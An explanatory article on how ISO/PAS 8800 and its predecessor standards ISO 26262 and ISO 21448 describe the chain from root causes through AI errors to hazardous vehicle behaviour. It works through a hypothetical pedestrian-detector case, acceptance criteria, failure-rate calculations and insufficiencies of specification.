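# Causes of AI errors and functional insufficiencies in ISO/PAS 8800

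## Faults, insufficiencies and AI systems: the terms the standards use

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is the first international specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It builds on two older standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic (E/E) systems malfunction. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model that links an AI system's wrong outputs to their origins and to what the vehicle then does. Much of the model's vocabulary comes from the two older standards, where ordinary words such as "fault" and "error" have specific meanings.

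A car has a front camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians in the images. A man in a dark raincoat crosses the road at dusk. The network detects no pedestrian, and the car does not brake. Engineers later check the camera, the processor and the code, and find that everything works as designed. The network's weights, the numbers that training produced, are also the ones the developers released. Under ISO 26262 the engineers would look for a fault, and it isn't obvious that there is one. Under ISO 21448 they would call the problem a functional insufficiency, but they would not have much of an explanation of where it came from.

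The case is invented, but similar incidents happen. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) cites a 2023 robotaxi incident in San Francisco in which the technical investigation found no hardware or software failure.

### Fault, error and failure in ISO 26262

In ISO 26262, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part of the vehicle fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when the part stops behaving as intended because of the fault. Suppose a solder joint on the camera's circuit board has a crack. The crack is a fault, and it may have no effect for months. Then vibration opens the joint, and whole rows of pixels read zero although the scene is bright. Those wrong values are an error. If the camera then no longer delivers a usable image, it has failed.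 The chain can repeat one level up, since the failed camera is a fault in the braking function.

Other fields use these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a general vocabulary for systems and software engineering, in which an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. A programmer's mistake is then an error that leads to a fault, whereas in ISO 26262 the fault comes first and leads to the error. Machine-learning engineers call any wrong prediction an error and seldom mean anything about its cause.

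ISO 26262 also classifies faults by how they arise. A random hardware fault occurs unpredictably during the life of a hardware element and follows a probability distribution. For example, connectors corrode, chips age, and radiation occasionally flips a bit in memory. Engineers can estimate how often such faults occur and add redundant parts or self-tests to catch them.

A systematic fault produces failures deterministically, so the same circumstances cause the same failure in every car with the same design. If a programmer swaps the red and blue channels in the image code, every copy of that code swaps them. A second computer running the same program doesn't help, because it has the same bug. Only a change to the design or the development process removes such a fault. Software doesn't wear out, so all its faults are systematic. It is disputed whether a trained network's failure to detect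 dark raincoats is also a systematic fault, because the failure is repeatable but no particular line of code is faulty.

The Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, determines how strictly engineers must guard against faults. To assign it, they carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment at the level of the whole vehicle. For each hazardous event, they rate how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in such a situation, and how well the driver or other people could still control it. Together, these ratings give a level from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. Events that need only ordinary quality management are labelled QM, which is not an ASIL according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018).

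An ASIL belongs to a requirement and determines which methods and safety measures developers have to apply. It isn't a measured error rate, so missing one pedestrian in a thousand does not give a detector an ASIL. Developers can lower the level on individual parts by assigning redundant requirements to sufficiently independent elements, such as a camera channel and a radar channel. ISO calls this ASIL decomposition, and it does not relax the requirements on random hardware failures.

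### Hazards without a fault

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448; ISO, 2022) explains that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality is safe and deals with deviations from it. The raincoat case is hard to place under this approach. If the developers intended the car to brake for whatever the network detects, then the car was unsafe even though it did what they intended.

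ISO 21448 addresses that gap. ISO first issued it as a preliminary specification in 2019, then in 2022 as a full standard that covers all levels of driving automation. It starts from the premise that a system that relies on sensing its surroundings can behave hazardously even without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. The function may fail to perceive its environment correctly. An algorithm may not be robust to variations in sensor input or weather, or it may make decisions that people on the road do not expect. ISO notes that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

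The central term is functional insufficiency, and it has two kinds.

An **insufficiency of specification** is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples include an uncommon road sign that the system cannot handle because it is missing from the specification, and an adaptive cruise control whose specification of following distance is incomplete, so the car drives too close to the one in front. The term applies both to the document a company calls its specification and to requirements that engineers derive later, for instance from a safety analysis or from assumptions about neighbouring systems.

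A **performance insufficiency** is a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO gives limited computing performance, limited sensor range and limited actuation as examples. In such cases the requirement may be clear, but the technology does not meet it.

Under both definitions, a weakness counts as an insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or leaves the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse. Until engineers establish such a contribution, the right term is "potential" functional insufficiency. For example, if a network confuses vans with small lorries but the car reacts to both in the same safe way, the network has a weakness but no functional insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448.

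An insufficiency can also have no effect until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that "serves as an initiator for a subsequent system reaction" that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, while the insufficiency is the system's low accuracy of perception or the algorithm's misclassification. In the raincoat case, dusk, dark clothing and a dark background would together make up the triggering condition. ISO also allows for several conditions that build up gradually.

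Some misuse can also be a trigger. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a town can directly set off the hazardous behaviour, so ISO treats this as a potential triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while supervising an assistance system makes wrong steering harder to control but does not cause it. ISO gives an example of this kind with a highway assistant and a driver-monitoring camera. Harm requires an inattentive driver, a condition that makes the assistant follow a wrong path, and a separate condition that keeps the camera from detecting the inattention. The example involves two functional insufficiencies, each with its own trigger.

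The terms also distinguish an element's output from the vehicle's behaviour. When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in a single element, such as the pedestrian detector, the immediate result is an inadequate output of that element, called an output insufficiency. It contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle either alone or together with the output insufficiencies of other elements. Whether the detector's weakness counts as single-point or multiple-point therefore depends on the rest of the system. It is a single-point functional insufficiency if braking depends on the camera alone, and a multiple-point one if the radar would also have to miss the pedestrian.

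Small changes to what the engineers find after the accident move the case from one term to another:

| What the engineers find | Term | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A memory cell has failed and corrupts the network's weights | Random hardware fault | ISO 26262 |
| The code that resizes the images cuts off the left edge of every frame | Systematic fault | ISO 26262 |
| No requirement covers pedestrians at dusk | Insufficiency of specification | ISO 21448 |
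| The camera cannot resolve a dark figure at the distance where braking has to begin | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
| Hardware, code, camera and requirements are all in order, and the trained network still misses the man | Performance insufficiency, by analogy with ISO's braking example | ISO 21448, extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |

"Performance insufficiency", in the last row, is a fair description of the network, but it would apply equally whether the training images contained no raincoats, the network was too small for the task, or training ended too early. To prevent the next accident, an engineer needs to know which of these was the cause.

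### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO 21448 already included functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in its overview of the causes of hazardous events and placed them within its scope, but many researchers found this coverage inadequate. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, agree with an earlier analysis that neither functional safety nor SOTIF sufficiently addresses AI's particular problems. They also observe that automotive standards addressed data far less explicitly than general AI standards did.

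ISO 21448 also left a gap in scope. It applies where safety depends on situational awareness that comes from complex sensors and algorithms, so it does not cover an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO gives this as an example of what ISO/PAS 8800 covers.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on 13 December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that include E/E systems with AI technology, in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and focuses mainly on machine learning. ISO describes its subject as the risk of undesired vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements. The first term comes from SOTIF (ISO 21448). The other two correspond to the two kinds of fault in ISO 26262, here called errors. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses malfunctions of an AI system by tailoring or extending ISO 26262, and functional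 insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not include vehicle-level hazard analysis. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, point out that it presupposes finished system-level safety analyses and requirements, and gives no specific method for connecting them to the AI-level analysis. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a sharper criticism. AI developers are supposed to receive target error rates that someone else has derived from the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle. According to the paper, existing standards do not provide this derivation for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. This is a practical problem in the raincoat case because no detector finds every pedestrian, and whether a given miss rate is inadequate depends on a requirement that has to come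 from outside ISO/PAS 8800.

### AI system, AI component, AI model

ISO/PAS 8800 separates three layers, and Nolte and colleagues quote the definitions of two. An AI system is an "item or element that utilises one or more AI models". An AI model is a construct of logical or arithmetical operations that generates an inference or prediction from input data "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

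That last phrase excludes many systems. Nolte and colleagues read the EU AI Act's definition as so broad that any sufficiently complex set of rules could qualify as AI, and they object similarly to ISO/IEC 22989, the general ISO vocabulary for AI. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a braking routine that only applies rules written by its programmers is not an AI model, but a trained network is. Nolte and colleagues would also count older expert systems that draw logical inferences from a knowledge base. This seems debatable, since people usually write those knowledge bases, but it makes little difference to present-day vehicle perception.

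The AI component is the level between the system and the model. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that a component can be an AI model or a pre- or post-processing step. The pedestrian detector might consist of code that resizes the images, the trained network, and code that discards detections with low confidence. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network and the AI system as a whole, but the conventional code before and after the network stays under ISO 26262, even though it is inside the AI system.

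The boundary can determine how engineers classify an accident. Perhaps the network did detect the man in the raincoat, with modest confidence, but the post-processing code discarded the detection because of a wrongly coded threshold. The AI system would still report an empty road, but the fault would be in ordinary software, and the ordinary rules for systematic faults would apply.

The encompassing system is the larger vehicle system that contains the AI system and allocates safety requirements to it. But if the AI developers cannot find suitable training data, or cannot show that the model generalises to new conditions, the designers of the encompassing system may have to restrict the conditions in which the function operates or add a different kind of sensor.

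Skoglund and colleagues apply the scheme to an AI model that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery, a much simpler task than pedestrian detection. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in the extreme case, to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. They add a conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature and can block the estimate to avoid thermal runaway. The monitor follows ISO 26262, and the estimator follows a process tailored to ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 21448 is not needed because there are no complex sensors. If the monitor cannot step in for every way the estimator can fail, some of the safety requirements stay with the AI model. A few physical limits may be enough to cover these failures for a battery, but it is much harder to imagine a simple monitor that can detect when a pedestrian is missing from an image.

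### Where the causal model is

The causal model takes up a small part of ISO/PAS 8800. Clause 3.4 defines the terms related to root causes, errors and failures. Clause 6.7, "Error concepts, fault models and causal models", contains the model and runs from page 24 to page 27 of the published edition. Clause 6.7.1 describes the cause-and-effect chain, 6.7.2 the classes of root cause, and 6.7.3 a classification of errors by their impact on safety. In the introduction, ISO presents the model as a proposal and uses it to derive safety requirements and measures for reducing risk. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld count 49 normative requirements, which a manufacturer must fulfil to claim conformity, and locate all of them in clauses 7 to 15. Nobody therefore has to comply with the causal model, which supplies concepts for the work that the later clauses require.

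The full text of these clauses is behind a paywall. "PAS" stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that ISO can produce faster than a full standard, but ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172 pages. The free preview contains the table of contents and the introduction but none of the definitions. Without the paid text, an account of the model has to rely on that preview, on authors such as Nolte and colleagues who quote or paraphrase the paid text, and on earlier research papers that proposed similar models. These sources carry different weight. A list of root causes in an earlier paper is evidence of how people in the field were thinking, but it is not ISO's list in 6.7.2.

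The terms may also change soon. In February 2026 ISO marked the specification for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered the first parts of a full international standard to be called ISO 8800. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1: Definitions and concepts* will set the vocabulary for the series. Its draft scope mentions only "AI errors" and no longer lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. "AI errors" looks like a single term for a wrong or inadequate output of an AI system or component, whatever the cause.

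## From root cause to AI error to hazardous behaviour

An AI error has its root cause somewhere in development, such as a gap in the training images, and may eventually lead to hazardous behaviour, such as a car failing to brake. Many AI errors have no such consequence. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian in one video frame but find her in the next, and the car still behaves as it should.

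ISO describes the chain in the paid text of ISO/PAS 8800, but the idea is older, and two earlier papers set out most of it.

### The dependability model of 2004

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) presents a general model of how computer systems fail. The model goes back to a joint committee on terminology that began work in 1980. Its chain of fault, error and failure resembles the one in ISO 26262, but the definitions differ. In this model, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

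This definition of a fault leaves room for judgement, because someone has to decide how far back to trace the cause. If a detector misses a man in a dark raincoat, the causal model allows an investigator to identify the fault as the network's weights, the training images that lacked raincoats, or the missing requirement that would have led someone to collect such images.

A fault stays dormant until the component receives an input that makes it produce an error. Avizienis and colleagues call this input the activation pattern. The error may then change into other errors inside the component. If an error reaches the component's output, the component fails, and that failure is a fault at the next level up, as in ISO 26262.

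Many errors stop before that point, which Avizienis and colleagues attribute to the system's structure and behaviour. The structure may include redundancy, which engineers usually add on purpose, although some systems have it by accident. As for behaviour, the program may never use the wrong value, or may overwrite it before using it.

### Burton's causal model of 2022

Simon Burton adapted this scheme to trained models in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022). He describes a pre-trained model that receives new inputs on the road, followed by a post-processing step that should prevent, detect or compensate for the model's errors. Limitations in the training data or the model architecture cause insufficiencies in the model. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose these insufficiencies, and the model then gives an erroneous output. If post-processing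 doesn't compensate well enough and an unsafe action can follow, Burton calls this a safety-related failure.

The model leaves out hardware and software faults in the computer that runs the network, although these can produce the same wrong outputs. Burton notes that a similar chain would apply to them, but he leaves them to functional safety standards such as ISO 26262.

At the end of the paper, Burton mentions that ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI and functional safety, are being developed, and he proposes that both refer to a causal model of safety. In a University of York profile, he says he convenes ISO's working group on safety and AI for road vehicles and leads the ISO/PAS 8800 project. The published specification does propose a causal model, so Burton's paper is the best public guide to the thinking behind clause 6.7. However, ISO's experts worked on the text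 for two more years and may have changed the model's links or their names.

The table describes the raincoat case in each vocabulary. The ISO column uses terms from ISO 21448 and the public parts of ISO/PAS 8800.

| Step | Avizienis and colleagues | Burton | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training images contain no dark raincoats | Origin of a fault | Cause | Root cause |
| The network detects dark figures poorly | Dormant fault | Insufficiency | Functional insufficiency |
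| A man in a dark raincoat crosses at dusk | Activation pattern | Triggering condition | Triggering condition |
| The network detects nobody | Error that becomes a failure of the network | Erroneous model output | Output insufficiency of the model |
| Post-processing doesn't correct the output | Failure of the AI system | Safety-related failure | Output insufficiency of the AI system |
| The car does not brake | Failure of the braking function | Violation of a safety goal | Hazardous behaviour |

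The middle rows cause the most confusion, because the same wrong output is an "error" or a "failure" depending on where one draws the system boundary. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists missed objects, ghost objects and wrong trajectory predictions as output insufficiencies, and also describes them as erroneous states of a component. On that reading, an output insufficiency is an error in the 2004 sense when the system is the whole car.

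### Where the chain can stop

A gap in the training data doesn't always cause an insufficiency in the network. If the images contain no raincoats but plenty of people in long dark coats, the network may have learned enough from the coats to recognise people in raincoats. Burton's examples of causes include distributional shift, where conditions on the road differ from those in the training data, and ontological uncertainty, which is insufficient knowledge of what the inputs can contain. Either makes an insufficiency more likely, but engineers have to test the trained model to find out whether it has one.

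The root cause of an AI model's weakness, such as an incomplete training set, can have its own root cause. The testing company UL illustrates the causal model in ISO/PAS 8800 with a training set that lacks a class of animal because the specification was insufficient. An AI model trained on this set may overlook or misclassify such an animal on the road, and the car may hit it.

**From insufficiency to activation.** Restricting the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the function is designed to operate, can keep out inputs that would activate an insufficiency. For example, a shuttle that drives only in daylight may never meet a dark figure at dusk. Pre-processing can also keep such inputs from the network. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, describes a traffic-sign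 detector in which pre-processing may reject images that are too dark or too noisy before they reach the network. The larger vehicle system can then go into a safe state. How often triggering conditions occur in traffic is a separate problem that affects every failure rate discussed below.

A difficult input can disturb the network without changing the result. Suppose the network normally gives pedestrians a confidence of 0.9 but gives the man in the raincoat 0.6. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the component still detects him. In the terms of Avizienis and colleagues, the error stays inside the component. With a threshold of 0.7, the component would miss him.

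Burton lists several kinds of post-processing that can keep a wrong output from becoming a failure of the AI system: checks that suppress outputs for unfamiliar inputs, redundant calculations, and plausibility checks, for instance on how fast the number of pedestrians can realistically change. The simplest case is a tracker that retains a detected pedestrian for a few frames. If the network misses her for two frames, the tracker still reports her and the car's behaviour doesn't change.

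Post-processing handles some errors better than others. A plausibility check can remove a false positive, a detection of something that isn't there, such as a "pedestrian" who appears for a single frame in the middle of a motorway. It has nothing to examine when the error is a false negative, a missed object, such as the man in the raincoat whom the network never detects. Burton points out that false negatives may be both harder to catch and more dangerous. It may therefore make sense to train the model to miss fewer people even if it produces some extra false alarms, as long as these are sporadic and a filter can remove them. Some classes of error may have no effective countermeasure during operation and can then be addressed only through design and training.

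A wrong output doesn't always violate a safety requirement, because requirements for trained models usually allow some deviation. One of Hawkins's requirements is that the AI system locate stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. An estimate 0.8 metres off is inaccurate but satisfies this requirement.

When an AI error violates a requirement, the rest of the vehicle may still prevent hazardous behaviour. A radar may detect the man the AI missed, or the car may already be slowing for a red light. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that, under ISO 21448, hazardous behaviour leads to a hazardous event only if it coincides with conditions in which it can do harm. For example, a car that brakes sharply on an empty road for an object that isn't there is behaving hazardously, but there is no collision because nobody is behind it.

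The later links also explain why a car can be unsafe even when its AI system meets every requirement. For example, if no requirement covers pedestrians at dusk, the system can fail to detect a pedestrian at dusk without violating any requirement.

### The safety contract and the measured failure rate

To say that an AI system has failed, engineers need to know what it had to do. They cannot write down the correct output for every possible image, so Burton uses a "safety contract", an idea from earlier work with colleagues. It has two parts. The assumptions A describe the conditions under which the system has to work, and the guarantees G describe what its output must then fulfil. The contract is:

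for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here M(i) is the system's output for input i, after post-processing. The output must meet the guarantees whenever the input meets the assumptions. The contract places no requirement on the output for other inputs.

The hard part is filling in A and G. Burton considers "detect a pedestrian in the road" too vague. Engineers have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the system must detect one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. The guarantees may also cover robustness to small changes in the input, or the model's confidence values. For example, about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

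Nobody can prove the contract for every image a car might meet, and a real detector would break it sooner or later. Burton therefore turns to the quantitative acceptance criteria of ISO 21448. Among the inputs that meet the assumptions, each weighted by how often it occurs in the ODD, the share that also meets the guarantees must be at least AC, the acceptance criterion. The trouble is that nobody knows the exact weights. As a substitute, Burton defines a measured failure rate in which every sample counts equally:

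λ = (number of samples that meet A but violate G) / (number of samples that meet A)

The system passes if 1 − λ > AC.

If a network makes 200 relevant errors in a test with 10,000 images that all meet the assumptions, and post-processing catches 180 of these errors, the diagnostic coverage is 90%. The other 20 errors cause the system as a whole to violate its guarantees, so the measured failure rate λ is 20 / 10,000 = 0.002. The share of acceptable outputs, 1 − λ, is 0.998, so the system does not meet an acceptance criterion of 0.999.

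The system can have at most nine violations and still pass. The developers could retrain the network so that it makes fewer than half as many errors, or improve post-processing until it catches more than 95% of them. They could also change the assumptions. If 15 of the 20 violations come from the 1,000 images taken at dusk, excluding dusk from the assumptions leaves 5 violations in 9,000 images. This raises 1 − λ to about 0.9994, and the system passes with the same network.

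Excluding dusk from the detector's input space is legitimate if the car doesn't rely on the detector at dusk. Hawkins reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the team responsible for the encompassing system when the AI system meets its requirements for only part of the input space. If nobody passes on the restriction, the car may still rely on the detector at dusk, where the improved performance figure doesn't apply.

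The equal weighting also affects the result. Dusk makes up 10% of this test set. If it made up only 2% of actual driving, the same network would have a weighted failure rate of about 0.0008 and would pass. Whether a detector passes therefore depends partly on which images the testers chose, and Burton accepts that any measured rate only approximates the rate on the road.

Sample size is a further limit. If the images are independent, 20 violations in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate between roughly 0.0012 and 0.0031 at 95% confidence, so chance is unlikely to explain this failure. Five violations would easily satisfy the formula, but the true rate could still be slightly above 0.001. Stricter targets require more precise estimates, and for very low rates the number of test images needed becomes impractical.

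For this reason, Burton doesn't think counting failures is enough and describes it as one of four categories of evidence. The others are tests of particular weaknesses in the model, evidence of how well measures during operation catch the remaining errors, and design-time measures such as better criteria for training data. Together, the four should reduce what he calls the "leap of faith" from test results to safety on the road. A table in his paper matches classes of error in a pedestrian detector with insufficiencies, causes and countermeasures.

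### Errors by their impact on safety

In the last example, all 20 violations count equally. A pedestrian missed at 15 metres adds as much to the total as one missed at 150 metres, although only the first may leave the car no time to brake.

Clause 6.7.3 of ISO/PAS 8800 classifies errors "based on the safety impact". The names and number of the classes are not public. Hawkins, who belongs to the British committee that mirrors the responsible ISO committee, reports two separate requirements from the paid text. Developers must define sufficient measures to ensure that the AI components fulfil their safety requirements, and sufficient measures to reduce the risk from "contributing AI errors" of those components. The phrase "contributing AI errors" suggests that ISO distinguishes errors that contribute to a risk from errors that don't, but it doesn't show how ISO separates the two or whether there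 are further classes.

In the older literature, Avizienis and colleagues suggest classifying errors by the failures they cause. An error can affect an output's content or timing, for example, and its consequences can range from minor to catastrophic. A pedestrian detection that is correct but arrives half a second late would be a timing error.

Engineers therefore can't classify an error from the network's output alone. Suppose a network labels a cyclist as a pedestrian. If the car treats both with the same caution, the error is harmless. If another part of the software uses the label to predict how fast the person will move, the same error may lead the car to pull out in front of the cyclist. If engineers later change that software, the class of the error can change even though the network stays the same.

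The order of errors in time also affects their impact. In Hawkins's example, the first requirement is that the component correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. Two detectors can both meet this requirement with very different patterns of errors over time.

Detector A misses each sign in 5% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The probability that it misses a given sign in five particular consecutive frames is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Detector B finds 95% of signs in every frame and never finds the other 5%, perhaps because they are faded or partly behind a branch. The probability that it misses a randomly chosen sign in all five frames is therefore 5%, about 160,000 times as high.

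| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a correct detection | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of missing five given frames in a row | About 3 in 10 million | 1 in 20 |
| Signs the detector never finds | Practically none | 1 in 20 |

A car has more than five frames in which to detect a stop sign. At 50 km/h it covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, during which a camera taking 30 frames a second captures about 170. Detector A has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing five frames in a row somewhere in that stretch, and even then it would usually detect the sign in the sixth. A tracker can easily bridge such gaps. With Detector B, the car drives past one stop sign in twenty without ever detecting it, and a tracker can't help because it has nothing to track.

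Real detectors lie between Detectors A and B. Successive video frames look almost the same, so whatever hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. Burton also distinguishes sporadic errors, which post-processing may filter out, from consecutive errors, which are harder to detect. His acceptance criterion for a pedestrian detector therefore requires each pedestrian within the critical range to be correctly detected "within any sequence of N images", where N depends on the application. If N is five, a pedestrian detector like Detector A would almost never fail the criterion, while one with Detector B's weakness would fail it for one pedestrian in twenty.

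Hawkins also recognises that the car gets several chances to find each sign, and writes that the quantity of interest is the probability of missing any single sign. Requiring detection in 95% of frames doesn't determine that probability. The requirement would also need a limit on consecutive misses, or evidence that the misses are close to independent.

### Where the target rates come from

The figures of 0.999 and 95% have to come from outside the AI system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that ISO/PAS 8800 takes them as given. BMW used the framework for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the objection is based on that project.

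With lower levels of automation, engineers can often avoid the problem. The paper gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant in which a simple mechanism limits the steering force, so the assistant can't pull the car out of its lane and the driver can correct any remaining error. One lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours might then be acceptable. Engineers can demonstrate that rate in test drives with the complete car, without working out how often the camera's network may be wrong.

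At Level 3 the driver isn't watching the road, so the tolerable failure rate is far lower and demonstrating it through test drives would take many years. Engineers therefore have to divide the vehicle's target among its components and test those. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* finds no workable method for this in the existing standards. ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they identify, which is impossible for a perception system that will always miss someone under some combination of conditions. ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle-level criterion down to the components but doesn't explain clearly how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800 starts from the component-level criteria that this step is supposed to produce.

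Others read ISO/PAS 8800 the same way without objecting. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the safety requirements already allocated to the AI system among the sources from which ISO recommends deriving AI safety requirements. Hawkins's example starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which comes from an analysis of the vehicle. He then moves to the probability of missing a single sign, and from there to the requirement of 95% of frames. He explains which factors enter each step, such as the frame rate and the braking distance, but does not show the arithmetic behind the 95%.

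ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to a reply in its introduction, which assigns hazard analysis and risk analysis to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific documents such as ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving systems. This division of labour is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave that work undone. The duty to report unmet requirements back to the encompassing system helps somewhat, because it lets the vehicle team correct an unrealistic target, but it gives no guidance on how to set the target in the first place.

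The gap was known before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues observed that safety cases for automated driving state requirements for the whole system, while safety cases for perception address the performance of a single component, and that no argument connected the two. They proposed a template for such an argument and tried it on a detailed case study.

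BMW's framework addresses this gap with redundancy and statistics. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. Allowing for the uncertainty of such small counts, the paper estimates their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that two or more miss the same pedestrian and the car fails to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Showing the same by testing the complete system would take around 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as many encounters.

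The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which the paper assumes only for a first analysis. If heavy rain made two of the sensors miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in 10,000, that alone would make the failure probability about nine times as high as the estimate. The two detectors raised the same problem, with frames instead of sensors. One can't calculate the error rate of the whole from the error rates of the parts without knowing how the errors coincide. The objection therefore seems justified for perception at Level 3 and above. Even if a developer follows ISO/PAS 8800 correctly and shows that a network meets its target, the target may be wrong.

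### From three terms to "AI errors"

The chain separates a wrong output from its cause, but the three terms in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 mix the two. "Output insufficiencies" describes an AI element's output, while "systematic errors" and "random hardware errors" describe causes. If a damaged memory cell corrupts a network's weights and the network misses a pedestrian, the missed detection looks just like an output insufficiency, although its cause counts as a random hardware error.

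An earlier version of the scope, quoted in a presentation by Simkin (2021), refers to safety-related errors of the AI element or vehicle "due to functional insufficiencies, classic systematic faults and random hardware faults". This wording has one effect and three possible causes, which fits the chain better. The catalogue entry for the final draft, which ISO put to a vote from August to October 2024, instead uses "insufficient performance and malfunctioning behaviour", a rewording of the older division between SOTIF and functional safety.

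The draft scope of the planned ISO 8800 series returns to naming a single effect, "AI errors", without its causes. It doesn't define the term, but Hawkins was already using it in January 2025 to cover errors from all three causes. His example deals with AI errors caused by functional insufficiencies of the machine-learning component, and he assumes that someone else handles those caused by random hardware failures or by systematic faults in the execution platform. If ISO adopts this usage, "AI error" will refer only to the effect, whatever its cause.

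That would suit the engineers who design post-processing, since a tracker has to bridge a missed frame whatever caused the miss. It would be less useful to the engineers who have to prevent further misses, because they need to know whether to replace a chip, correct a program or collect more images.

The series is at an early stage. ISO registered Part 1 in October 2026, and it is at stage 20.00, before the committee has a draft to vote on. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements, has the same "AI errors" scope. It entered the catalogue on 3 March 2026 at stage 00.00, as a proposal for a new project. Part 2 is meant to set requirements for any AI technology, and later parts are meant to refine them for particular methods such as machine learning.

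ISO briefly had a competing proposal for Part 2, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. It would have been another Publicly Available Specification, and it kept the three terms of 2024. ISO abandoned it on 16 March 2026 and gave no reason in its catalogue. The committee may simply have preferred a full international standard, so the decision is weak evidence that the experts rejected the old terms. Part 1 will have to define "AI error", and the 2024 terms remain in force until ISO publishes it.

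## Insufficiencies of specification

An AI system can meet all its requirements and still contribute to an accident because some requirements are wrong or missing. ISO 21448 calls this an insufficiency of specification, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sums up as incomplete requirements.

A specification can contain a wrong requirement as well as lack a necessary one, so "incomplete" is slightly too narrow. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives the example of a specification that sets an inadequate braking level for some scenario. For a single element, the example is an object detector whose specified range doesn't suit the ODD. If the specified range is right but the detector misses too many obstacles, the problem is a performance insufficiency.

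The scope statement of ISO 21448 mentions performance insufficiencies only for the car's electrical and electronic elements. At vehicle level, it lists only insufficiencies of specification. This makes sense because a description of how the car should behave has no sensors or processors that could underperform.

### Missing requirements, vague requirements and wrong objectives

ISO's scope statement distinguishes only between the vehicle and its elements. With a trained model, the specification can be flawed in the vehicle requirements, the AI system requirements, or the training objective.

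Suppose nobody has specified what an automated car should do when a police officer stops traffic at a green light. The perception network correctly detects the officer and the green light, but the car drives on. No test of the network would reveal this gap in the vehicle-level specification, because all of the network's outputs are correct.

A requirement on the AI system can be too vague to use. Burton's "detect a pedestrian in the road", for example, leaves open whether a person on an e-scooter counts. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, give a more exact requirement: the system must locate hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres, and may exceed that tolerance only at a stated rate. Burton also suggests that errors may have to be spread equally across classes of input. Without such a rule, a detector could miss 20% of wheelchair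 users and still have an average miss rate just under 1%, if wheelchair users make up 1% of the test set and it misses 0.8% of everyone else.

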